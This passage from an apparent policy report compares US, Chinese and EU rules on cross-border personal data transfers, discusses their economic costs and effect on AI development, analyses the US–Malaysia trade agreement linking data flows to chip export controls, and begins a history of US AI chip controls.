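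The other three kinds of contract, with vendors, employees and investors, are **restricted**. An American company can hire a Chinese firm to store its customers' location data, but it must follow security requirements from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It must also track the data flows, commission an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. A company that uses its own safeguards instead breaks the rule, even if it believes they work equally well.

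The rule exempts much ordinary commerce. An online marketplace can send a customer's card number and address to a Chinese merchant to fill an order, although a payment processor can't sell the same records. Another exemption lets a hospital give a Chinese laboratory bulk genomic data as part of work under a federal grant, but the rule would forbid the same arrangement if the work were privately funded.

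### What the rule takes from export controls

The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes the programme as "what are effectively export controls", and much of its design follows the steps used to license chip exports. Officials name the destinations, define the controlled items with numerical thresholds and make companies check who the recipient is. Companies can apply for a licence to make a deal the rule would otherwise forbid. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the department reviews applications under a presumption of denial, the policy BIS applied to H200 chips for China until January 2026.

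Other features of the data rule come from financial sanctions. It is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, and it follows the Treasury's long-standing practice of extending sanctions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. BIS's similar rule for the Entity List is still on hold, so for now a foreign subsidiary of a listed Chinese company may be able to buy American goods that its parent can't, while the data rule already covers both.

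The data rule differs most from chip controls after the first sale, because it relies on contracts, whereas US jurisdiction follows an advanced chip from one owner to the next. An American company that sells bulk sensitive data to a French firm must make the buyer promise not to resell it to covered persons, and must report any suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. The Justice Department expects the seller to check on the buyer. If the seller has done so and the buyer breaks the promise anyway, the department would generally not hold the seller responsible.

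The rule is looser still about foreign cloud services. In one of the examples in eCFR, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud provider that is not a covered person, and the provider hires people who live in a country of concern to manage the database. This is lawful unless the American company set it up to evade the rule. That is a large gap in a rule meant to keep such people away from this data, and a government can't recall a dataset once someone has copied it.

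### The data-broker law and enforcement so far

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 applies only to data brokers, but it is stricter. It bars them from providing Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if owners based in those countries hold at least 20 per cent of it. The Act sets no minimum volume, so selling one person's medical file to such a buyer can violate it.

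The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the act. *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to 13 brokers on 9 February 2026, urging them to review their practices. The template letter (FTC, 2026) came from its Bureau of Consumer Protection, which now polices data sales to foreign governments as well as misleading advertisements.

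Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* supports the act's aim but argues that drafting flaws make responsible enforcement nearly impossible. It first calls on Congress to add a knowledge requirement and narrow the definition of foreign control. The need for a knowledge requirement is hard to dispute, because under the current act a broker could break the law by selling to a European company without knowing that a Chinese investor held a fifth of the shares.

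Enforcement of both measures appears to have been light. The FTC's letters were warnings, and until July 2025 the Justice Department did not prioritize civil enforcement against companies that were trying to comply. Private plaintiffs have also tried to use the Justice Department's rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in California alleging that Google shared users' sensitive information with the Chinese retailer Temu and with a firm the Pentagon calls a "Chinese military company". Online advertising is a likely place for violations because an auction for a single advert can send a phone's location to many bidders at once.

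### China's three routes

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers exports of personal data to every country. A company must use one of three routes to send the data abroad unless it is exempt. Since March 2024, the route has depended mainly on how many people's data the company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

| Personal data exported this year | What the company needs |
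|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three routes |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

The **security assessment** is the most demanding. The company first does its own review of the transfer's risks, then applies to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can refuse. Officials consider the volume and sensitivity of the data, the contract with the recipient, and the laws of the recipient's country. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment whatever the volume, and so does any company exporting "important data", a security category that can include commercial or industrial records.

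The regulator wrote the **standard contract**. The exporter and the foreign recipient sign it without changing its core terms, and the exporter files it with the provincial authorities. Under **certification**, an approved outside body vouches for how a company handles its transfers. This suits multinational groups that constantly move data among their own offices.

The 2024 regulations relaxed the system considerably. Previously, a company could need an assessment if it had exported ordinary data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The regulator raised that threshold to one million and shortened the counting period. It also exempted data needed to fulfil a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking or bank transfer, and the employee data that multinationals need to manage staff.

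Free-trade zones can loosen the rules further by adopting a negative list, a list of the data that still needs official procedures before it leaves the country. All other data can leave without them. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its system in May 2026, making compliance easier for foreign-invested companies.

Regulators have become tougher on companies that stay above the limits. In July 2026 the Shanghai authorities announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, against the mainland business of the travel group Trip.com. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the largest yet for breaking the data-export rules. The law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover in serious cases. The authorities said only that the company had not met the assessment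 requirements. Since flight and hotel bookings are exempt, China Briefing infers that the company was also exporting data its customers' contracts did not require.

### European adequacy and the transatlantic framework

Companies in the EU can send personal data abroad most easily to countries with an adequacy decision, such as Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. For other destinations, they normally need safeguards such as standard contractual clauses.

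The European Commission's adequacy decision for the United States, adopted in July 2023, is unusual in being partial. It covers only American companies that publicly commit to the privacy principles of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. The FTC can act against those that break their commitments, and a Data Protection Review Court in the United States hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

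The framework is still in force, but Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, has challenged it on two grounds. He argues that the Review Court is not independent and that US intelligence agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal is now before the EU's top court, the Court of Justice.

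The other challenge comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision had relied on the FTC's independence. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, asked the Commission in July to review the framework. The privacy group noyb says in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transatlantic transfers. Max Schrems, whose cases brought down the framework's two predecessors, was drafting a new complaint but had not filed it by 19 November 2026.

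At a conference that month, officials from both sides said they were not worried. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling did not affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses.

Klingvall's reassurance holds only if the Court of Justice rejects the framework because the FTC is not independent. Companies could then use standard clauses instead. If the court agreed with Latombe about surveillance, the clauses would also be at risk, because a contract between two companies can't bind an intelligence agency. The court ruled in 2020 that exporters using the clauses must check whether the destination's laws undermine the protection they provide.

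### Destination, ownership or safeguards

The three systems can treat the same transfer very differently. Suppose a hospital group wants to store health records on 50,000 of its patients with a Malaysian cloud company that is half-owned by a Chinese conglomerate.

An American hospital group using the Malaysian cloud company must meet CISA's requirements, because the company's ownership makes it a covered person and the records cover well over the threshold of 10,000 people. If the conglomerate cut its stake to 49 per cent by selling shares to a Malaysian investor, the cloud company would normally no longer be covered, even with the same servers and staff.

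A French group sending records to Malaysia would need standard clauses or another safeguard, because Malaysia has no adequacy decision. European law has no ownership threshold, but the group would still have to assess whether Chinese law could give Beijing access to the records through the recipient's Chinese parent company. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. TikTok appealed.

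A Chinese hospital group exporting sensitive data on more than 10,000 people would need a security assessment. This would apply even if the provider receiving the data were Malaysian-owned or located in France, although officials would consider the recipient country's laws when deciding whether to approve the transfer.

| | Destination country | Recipient's ownership | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
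| United States | Six named countries trigger the rule | A half share held from those countries also triggers it | Can make vendor, employment and investment deals lawful, but not data sales |
| China | No list, but officials weigh local law in an assessment | No ownership threshold | Volume and sensitivity determine which route applies |
| European Union | An adequacy decision removes the need for extra safeguards | Relevant if it exposes the data to another country's law | Required for most transfers to countries without adequacy |

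These differences affect what a partner can do to improve its position. A country can earn an EU adequacy decision by changing its law, and Japan adopted extra rules for European data to get one. The same reform would gain a country nothing under the US rule, which mostly leaves companies outside the six countries alone unless they have owners from those countries. Companies with such owners can become acceptable only by changing their shareholders. China's system is open to any recipient, but it gives officials the most discretion over large transfers.

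### What restrictions cost

The main global estimates come from the OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). According to ITIF, the study combined a business questionnaire with statistical estimates, then simulated policy changes using the WTO's Global Trade Model. It is unusual in counting both a cost and a benefit of data rules, which make trade more expensive but can also make customers more willing to trade because they trust companies with their data.

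In the most extreme scenario, where every economy fully restricts data flows, global GDP falls by 4.5 per cent and exports by 8.5 per cent. With world output at roughly $110 trillion, the GDP loss is about $5 trillion a year. GDP and exports also fall in the opposite scenario, where every government abolishes its data-flow rules, because the loss of trust outweighs the savings from lighter regulation.

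The economic gains are largest when every government allows data transfers with safeguards. According to the OECD, exports would then rise by 3.6 per cent and GDP by 1.77 per cent.

The direction of these results is more useful than the exact figures. The OECD and WTO present them as hypothetical scenarios and say the report does not aim to measure the current rules precisely. The trust effect is also hard to estimate, and the case against abolishing regulation depends entirely on it. A model of trade and GDP also cannot measure security benefits, such as how many officials avoided blackmail because a broker could not sell their location history.

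The figures also do not estimate the cost of the US data security rule. The rule covers selected data going to six countries and their companies, so its cost should be a small fraction of the cost of worldwide isolation. Oxford Economics notes that the same modelling finds a large difference between targeted restrictions and economy-wide localisation. It also warns that the costs spread well beyond technology companies to finance, logistics and manufacturing. A narrow American rule could therefore still be expensive if it persuaded many other governments to adopt broad ones.

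### Whether withholding data slows a rival's AI

The Justice Department says that rivals can use Americans' data to "develop AI and military capabilities", but much of its reasoning is about how AI makes personal data more dangerous. Its *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) argues that software can search huge datasets for people worth targeting. It cites a 2020 US intelligence assessment that AI and foreign citizens' data would let China automate the search for targets of propaganda and censorship abroad.

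The department's leading examples concern surveillance. The magazine *WIRED* bought phone location data from an American broker and tracked as many as 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The reporters could map the base's entrances and trace people's routines after they left. This is strong evidence for government restrictions on such sales, but it has little to do with training AI models.

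The thresholds also make much more sense as a defense against espionage than as a limit on AI development. A list of 1,001 phones could help a spy find a target, but it is a tiny dataset for an AI developer. If the main aim were to slow China's AI industry, the department could have set much higher thresholds and covered far more kinds of data.

General-purpose language models learn mostly from text, computer code and images, most of which the rule does not restrict. Chinese developers can collect the same public web pages as American developers and buy private data elsewhere. They can also train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. Withholding Americans' bank records or fingerprints probably makes almost no difference to how well a general-purpose model reasons or writes code.

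Medical and genetic AI is a more plausible case. Good records are scarce and expensive, and a diagnostic model trained only on Chinese patients may work less well on people with different ancestry. Zhang's warning that Chinese models would suffer without foreign medical images is consistent with this. But China has more than a billion potential patients and can seek data from other countries. Losing American records would probably hurt Chinese companies more when they tried to sell medical AI abroad than when they built it for Chinese hospitals.

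Factory logs and engineering records might be more useful to a competitor, but the data security rule doesn't cover them because they are not personal data. Some may count as controlled technology under the export regulations. To withhold training data in general, a government would need a much broader law, which would be difficult to enforce for material that anyone can download.

The rule does apply to AI models in one situation, when a model can reproduce the restricted data it was trained on. In an example from the eCFR, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. The subsidiary can't license the chatbot to its parent if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce those records when prompted. This protects the patients, but a developer could avoid the restriction by making sure the chatbot doesn't leak their records. The parent could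 then still gain the capability the model learned from them.

### Privacy and development objections to free data flows

Some supporters of limits on data exports care little about rivalry with China. Privacy advocates object that free-flow rules treat data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, as a barrier that governments must justify to trade officials. Without limits, a company may move records to a country with weak enforcement, where the people in those records have no practical way to complain.

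The OECD-WTO modelling supports part of this objection, since abolishing data rules makes the world poorer. It also supports the usual reply that governments can protect people without keeping their data in the country, because the gains in the middle scenario come from safeguards that apply when data moves. Local storage may even give people less privacy if they need protection from their own government.

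Developing countries have a different complaint, which is that foreign companies use their citizens' data to build profitable services and then charge them for those services. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a G20 declaration in Osaka that promoted free data flows. India's foreign secretary called data a new form of wealth and wanted countries to negotiate the rules at the WTO, because developing countries would have more say there. Supporters of local storage also hope it will bring data centres, skilled jobs and tax revenue.

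Supporters of free data flows reply that the cost of localisation falls mostly on local businesses. A small exporter in a country with few data centres may pay more for worse cloud services, while a large foreign company can afford to build its own servers there. Data centres employ relatively few people once they are running, and storing data locally doesn't create local companies able to use it.

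That reply is convincing about cost but less so about who benefits. A 1.77 per cent rise in world GDP could still go mainly to countries that already have large technology companies. Governments can pursue some of their aims more cheaply, for example by requiring banks to give regulators immediate access to records wherever they are stored. This access helps regulators supervise banks, but it doesn't give the country a larger share of the profits from its citizens' data.

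## Trade deals that join data flows to export controls

For years the United States sought promises in trade agreements that other governments would not block data flows, and it ran its export controls separately. Since 2025 it has put both subjects into the same deals and used tariffs to get partners to sign.

### Data promises on their own

The digital chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, is one of the strictest American versions. Its commitment to allow data flows covers personal data and has the usual exception for legitimate public policy objectives, but its ban on requiring local servers has no such exception. If Mexico broke either commitment, the United States could take the dispute to a panel.

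The USMCA deals with security mainly through a self-judging exception, which lets each member decide when its own security justifies setting aside the agreement's obligations. It did not require Mexico and Canada to copy American export controls. However, one clause, plainly written with China in mind, applies if a member signs a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country. The other two can then leave on six months' notice and keep a deal between themselves.

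Japan's Data Free Flow with Trust initiative is much looser and imposes no treaty obligations. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed in 2019 that data move freely between countries that trust one another's rules on privacy, security and intellectual property. The initiative has led to declarations and, since 2023, a G7-backed programme of work at the OECD.

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum runs a system that certifies companies. The United States and six Asia-Pacific partners set up the forum in 2022 and moved the existing system there from APEC, the regional economic grouping. This opened the system to countries outside the region and left China and Russia, both APEC members, with no say in it. Some countries, including Japan and Singapore, accept a company's certificate as a legal basis for sending it personal data, but European law does not.

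Asian governments have also written digital trade rules without the United States. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and China applied to join a year later. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) substantially concluded talks on its own digital economy agreement in October 2025. A country such as Malaysia can choose from several sets of digital rules, some of which include China or may later.

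### The American reversal at the WTO

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals to protect data flows, ban forced localisation and stop governments from demanding source code. The proposals were part of negotiations among about 90 WTO members on an electronic commerce agreement. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said that many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that trade rules should leave room for those debates. Congress was considering privacy and competition bills at the time, and technology companies could have used a binding trade commitment to argue against them.

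Senator Ron Wyden called the decision a win for China. Supporters of the decision worried that the usual exceptions were too narrow, since a government defending a privacy law before a panel may have to show that no milder measure would have worked. The bulk-data order that President Biden signed four months later lends some support to that worry, although Washington could probably have defended the order on security grounds.

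In July 2024 the remaining negotiators finished a text that has no general rule on data flows or localisation. It covers less disputed matters, such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection. The United States did not endorse it, partly because American officials thought its security exception was too weak. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, and India has objected, so supporters have looked for ways to apply it among themselves.

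In 1998 WTO members separately agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films, and they kept renewing this moratorium. India, Indonesia and South Africa complained that it cost developing countries revenue as trade moved online. In 2024 ministers extended it until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. That conference, held in Yaoundé in March 2026, ended without a further extension, and the moratorium appears to have lapsed.

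Without the moratorium, a government that has made no other commitment has more freedom to tax downloads at the border, so bilateral promises become more valuable to American technology companies.

### The threat to withhold chips

On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened higher tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that kept digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech* quotes his social media post, in which he said he would "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". A digital services tax is a levy on the revenue that large online companies earn in a country, and many of the companies that pay it are American.

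Washington had justified its chip controls as a way to keep computing power from rivals and their militaries, a purpose unrelated to a French tax on online advertising. Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) reports that a European Commission spokeswoman replied the next day that the EU and its members had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their territory.

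Trade pressure over digital taxes had already produced mixed results. According to Euronews' *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025), Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, shortly before the tax was due to take effect, to placate Trump. The United Kingdom considered cutting its 2 per cent tax but secured a trade deal without doing so.

Washington appears never to have carried out the chip threat. It had an obvious occasion to do so in July 2026, when the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. Trump instead announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs and other sanctions against unfair trade practices. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The US Trade Representative warned that the fine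 created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). Trump has also threatened a 100 per cent tariff on goods from EU countries that plan new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

Tariffs are easier to use in these disputes than chip restrictions. If the United States refused to sell chips to Europe, Nvidia would lose customers and the administration would undermine its own campaign to spread American AI. But the threat showed partners that a dispute over tax could affect their access to chips, and they can't be sure that a later administration will be as restrained.

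### What Malaysia agreed to

Two months after the threat, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia matters to chip policy because its factories do roughly 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing, and it has become a major location for data centres. The full text is in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

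Article 3.2 requires Malaysia to ensure that companies can transfer data electronically "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections". The USMCA's commitment on data transfers has no equivalent condition about trust. The new agreement does not define a trusted border or provide a procedure for deciding which borders qualify. The phrase fits American policy after 2024, since the United States can hardly ask for unconditional data flows while it bars bulk data sales to six countries. Malaysia could also use the phrase to justify restricting a transfer, by arguing that a particular route or recipient was not trustworthy.

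Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before it enters a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The United States has no matching duty to consult Malaysia, and the article gives it no formal veto. Existing agreements such as RCEP and the CPTPP should fall outside the article because they are not new, but a future agreement that includes China might be covered.

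Other digital articles forbid discriminatory digital services taxes and most demands for American companies' source code or technology. Malaysia must also support a permanent WTO ban on duties on electronic transmissions.

Article 5.2 links these promises to export controls. Malaysia must bring its own rules into line with "all unilateral export controls" that Washington has "in force". It must stop its companies from backfilling, which means selling a rival what American firms no longer sell it. It must also cooperate with the aim of restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists.

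Suppose a factory in Penang makes a testing machine without American parts or technology, and a Chinese chipmaker wants it because BIS has blocked exports of the American equivalent. The foreign direct product rule might not apply to the Malaysian machine, but Article 5.2 would still require Malaysia to stop the sale under its own law. The clause can therefore cover sales outside American jurisdiction. Malaysian customs officers can also inspect a shipment in Penang much more easily than BIS can.

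How far this duty extends over time is less clear, because "in force" could mean the controls that existed when Malaysia signed or whatever controls Washington has at a given moment. On the broader reading, Malaysia would have to follow future American rules that it had no part in writing. However, the article lets Malaysia act through its "domestic regulatory process", which gives it some control over timing and method.

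In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls and investment reviews. This is the closest the agreement comes to offering easier access to chips. Because the clause says "may" rather than the "shall" used for Malaysia's main duty, BIS could refuse every Malaysian application without breaking the agreement.

Under Article 5.3, the United States may end its trade agreement with Malaysia if Malaysia signs a new bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential US interests, and consultations fail. It may then restore the 24 per cent tariff rate it set for Malaysia in April 2025. The clause resembles the USMCA's provision on non-market countries, but "essential U.S. interests" is a broader and vaguer test. Under Article 7.5, either government can also leave for any reason on 180 days' notice.

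There is no dispute panel. A government that believes the other has broken a promise should seek consultations when practicable, but it can then act under its own law. For a small country facing a larger partner, this is considerably worse than the USMCA.

### The argument in Malaysia

Opposition politicians and other critics in Malaysia argued that the agreement gave up control of foreign policy. Article 5.1 gave them good grounds, because it requires Malaysia to match certain American import restrictions on third countries or agree on a timetable for doing so. Combined with Article 5.2, this could draw Malaysia into American measures against China, its largest trading partner. Five opposition MPs sued Anwar and the government over the agreement. The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reports that the government asked the court in June 2026 to strike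 out the case.

Ministers answered that Malaysia would act only on concerns it shared with the United States, and only through its own laws. The text partly supports them, since Article 5.1 refers to a "shared economic or national security concern" and Article 7.1 recognises both governments' existing rights under WTO agreements to protect essential security. Supporters could also note that the agreement promised lower tariffs for an economy that depends heavily on exports. The ministers' defence is weaker for export controls, because Article 5.2's duty to align with unilateral American controls covers "all" of them and does not depend on a shared concern.

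Malaysia tightened its own rules three months before it signed the trade deal, so Article 5.2 can't have caused the change. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse an unlisted item. The ministry acted under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so it didn't need a new treaty. American pressure over diverted chips and the tariff talks then under way probably both contributed.

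The permit is also narrower than the article. It covers American chips passing through Malaysia, which the government can restrict without limiting which Chinese customers Malaysian manufacturers may serve. Malaysia has more reason to resist the article's wider duty, because its own companies would lose sales.

### An agreement without its tariff

Malaysia's main reward for promising to align its export controls was a US tariff of 19 per cent on most goods, instead of the higher rates Trump had threatened. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers statute Trump had used did not authorise such tariffs, and he replaced them with a temporary worldwide tariff of 10 per cent. Malaysia's goods then faced the same rate as those of countries that had made no promises.

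| Date | US tariff on most Malaysian goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24% announced, then paused | Emergency powers |
| August 2025 | 19% | Emergency powers |
| February 2026 | 10% | Temporary import surcharge |
| July 2026 | 10% | Section 301, forced labour |
| Proposed November 2026 | 18%, or up to 25% | Section 301, excess capacity |

The ruling also weakened the penalty in Article 5.3, which allowed the United States to bring back a tariff from April 2025. Washington could no longer lawfully charge that tariff on the same basis, so it would need another statute to impose an equivalent one.

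Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then described the agreement as "null and void", but Malaysia gave no formal notice of withdrawal. The agreement had not yet taken effect, because both governments must first confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) shows that it was still unratified in June, and the 10.1% rise suggests that trade was doing well enough without it. In July, Johari promised to carry out assessments and engage MPs before the government decided on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

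The United States soon imposed new tariffs, this time over forced labour. Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026) reports that duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent were imposed on 60 economies on 24 July. Malaysia got the lowest rate, but Yusof's *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026) explains that keeping it depends on promised labour reforms. The reciprocal trade agreement includes a promise to ban imports made with forced labour within two years of entering into force, and Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) likewise reports that Malaysia has two years to meet its commitments. Parts of the "void" agreement were therefore still guiding policy.

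In November, USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies had unreasonable policies on manufacturing capacity, and it proposed a tariff of up to 18 per cent for Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) adds that the rate could rise to 25 per cent if the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. Johari, who had dismissed the agreement after the court ruling, now relied on it. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026) reports that he insisted total US tariffs must not exceed 19 per cent.

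The United States and Malaysia may be calculating the total tariff differently. Johari told parliament that the new 18 per cent could be added to the existing 10 per cent, for a total of 28 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). But Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account and would not simply add the new rate to them. If that means a combined 18 per cent, Malaysia's rate would rise by eight points but stay just below the promised ceiling.

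Even if the agreement were in force, it would give Malaysia a weak case. Article 7.4 allows either government to impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its economic security, and USTR describes excess capacity as one such practice. The 19 per cent rate was a real political promise, but the text gives Washington several ways to exceed it.

By early December 2026 the agreement had been signed but apparently not ratified, and both governments were still using it to bargain. Only the 10 per cent forced-labour tariff was in effect, with the final excess-capacity rate due in the first quarter of 2027. BIS had also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, despite the cooperation that Article 5.2 was supposed to reward.

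### How other deals handle the same subjects

The administration asked larger partners for less, or at least accepted vaguer language. The United Kingdom's May 2025 deal sets out general terms and is expressly not legally binding. Indonesia agreed to a framework in July 2025 and signed a full agreement in February 2026, a day before the Supreme Court's ruling. The EU and the United States issued a joint statement in August 2025, four days before Trump's chip threat.

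| | Malaysia, signed agreement | Indonesia, 2025 framework | EU, joint statement | UK, general terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ensure transfers across "trusted borders" | Recognise the US as protecting personal data adequately | No general promise on data flows | Negotiate digital trade provisions |
| Export controls | Align with all unilateral US controls and prevent backfill | Cooperate | Cooperate, and adopt technology security requirements in line with US ones | Cooperate |
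| Chip access | US may give credit for cooperation | No specific promise | US will try to ease exports once security requirements are in place | No specific promise |
| Rival trade deals | US may terminate and restore tariffs | No such clause | No such clause | No such clause |

Indonesia's data promise is the most precise. Indonesian law makes it easier to send personal data to countries with adequate protection, and the framework commits Indonesia to recognise the United States as one of them. This helps an American cloud company more than Malaysia's undefined "trusted borders". Officials usually study another country's privacy law before recognising its protection as adequate, but Indonesia committed to approval first, as part of a tariff bargain, while the United States still had no general federal privacy statute.

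The EU's statement links security to chips most clearly. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements to stop the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would then try to make exports easier, but it did not commit to doing so. Malaysia's agreement has no comparable sequence of steps.

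The EU kept more freedom on both subjects. It promised not to adopt network usage fees, which telecoms companies could charge large online services for carrying their traffic, but it kept its digital competition and content laws. Because member states grant export licences, the joint statement would not require a Dutch or German minister to follow a new American control they disagreed with.

European officials now face the same tariff problem as Malaysia. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, reports that on 25 November the Commission told the United States to respect the agreed 15 per cent tariff ceiling. The European Parliament had insisted on safeguards in case the United States broke its commitments. USTR's draft rate for the EU is also 15 per cent, and Newsroom America reports that the proposal reflects the existing deal. So far, the EU has kept its negotiated rate while promising much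 less on export controls than Malaysia did.

### What linkage buys and what it risks

Export controls require a partner's companies to give up sales, often for a security benefit that the partner values less than Washington does. Linking these controls to a trade deal lets Washington offer lower tariffs in return, which can compensate the country as a whole even if the firms that lose Chinese customers get nothing. Combined talks can also involve a head of government who would never attend a technical meeting on chip licences. Malaysia's promise to prevent backfill would have been hard to get from such a meeting.

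The drawback of these deals is that security cooperation comes to depend on tariff law. The Supreme Court's ruling did not concern chips, but it removed Malaysia's main reason to accept Article 5.2. The ruling left Malaysia's chip permit in place because the permit rests on a Malaysian statute. Controls meant to last are probably better placed in a partner's domestic law than in a tariff agreement that either side can leave in six months.

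Linking export controls to trade disputes can also make a partner doubt the reason for a control. Malaysian officials may accept that smuggled chips help China's military. They have less reason to accept that rationale if Washington also threatens to withhold chips over a digital tax, because the same restriction then looks like ordinary commercial pressure, even if the threat is never carried out.

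November's tariff proposals further complicate the decision whether to sign. According to Newsroom America, a reciprocal trade agreement would cut Singapore's draft rate from 20 to 10 per cent, Vietnam's from 35 to 20 and India's from 25 to 17. These are large cuts, but Malaysia signed more than a year earlier and faces 18 per cent, so Singapore could get a much better rate by waiting. Malaysia's promise to align its export controls also did not keep it off the November list for chip licences. Washington could fairly answer that Malaysia never ratified the agreement.

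A more definite reward would help. The exemption for Japanese and Dutch lithography machines is a useful model because it is written into BIS regulations and depends on the partner's own export controls rather than the discretion of officials in Washington. Malaysia could have asked for something similar, such as a licence exception for data centres that meet agreed security standards, starting when its own export controls took effect.

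## Which countries may buy advanced AI chips

In 2024 a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy as many advanced AI chips as it could afford. A US rule of January 2025 would have capped Malaysia's purchases, but BIS decided that May not to enforce it. Since November 2026 the same company has needed a licence. Malaysia tightened its own export controls over this period, so the reversals happened because US officials repeatedly changed their minds about which buyers were safe.

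### The first controls, 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls applied to China and to certain companies on the Entity List. BIS later explained that officials believed Chinese military and intelligence services could use advanced chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and monitor citizens, and that even small quantities would help. Companies in most other countries could keep buying without limit, and officials paid little attention to what happened to chips outside China.

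This left Chinese companies able to get chips through a foreign subsidiary or a trader in a third country. BIS addressed both routes in October 2023. It extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries on its lists of national security and missile concerns, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Israel was on the missile list too, but BIS exempted it as a close partner.

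BIS also began requiring a licence for chip sales anywhere in the world to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule covered a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, but a Singaporean-owned company could still buy freely. Officials had come to assume that some partners would let chips be diverted, and that a Chinese company stays under Beijing's influence wherever it registers a subsidiary.

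### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

Five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which reversed the default by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country. Exceptions to this requirement sorted countries into three groups.

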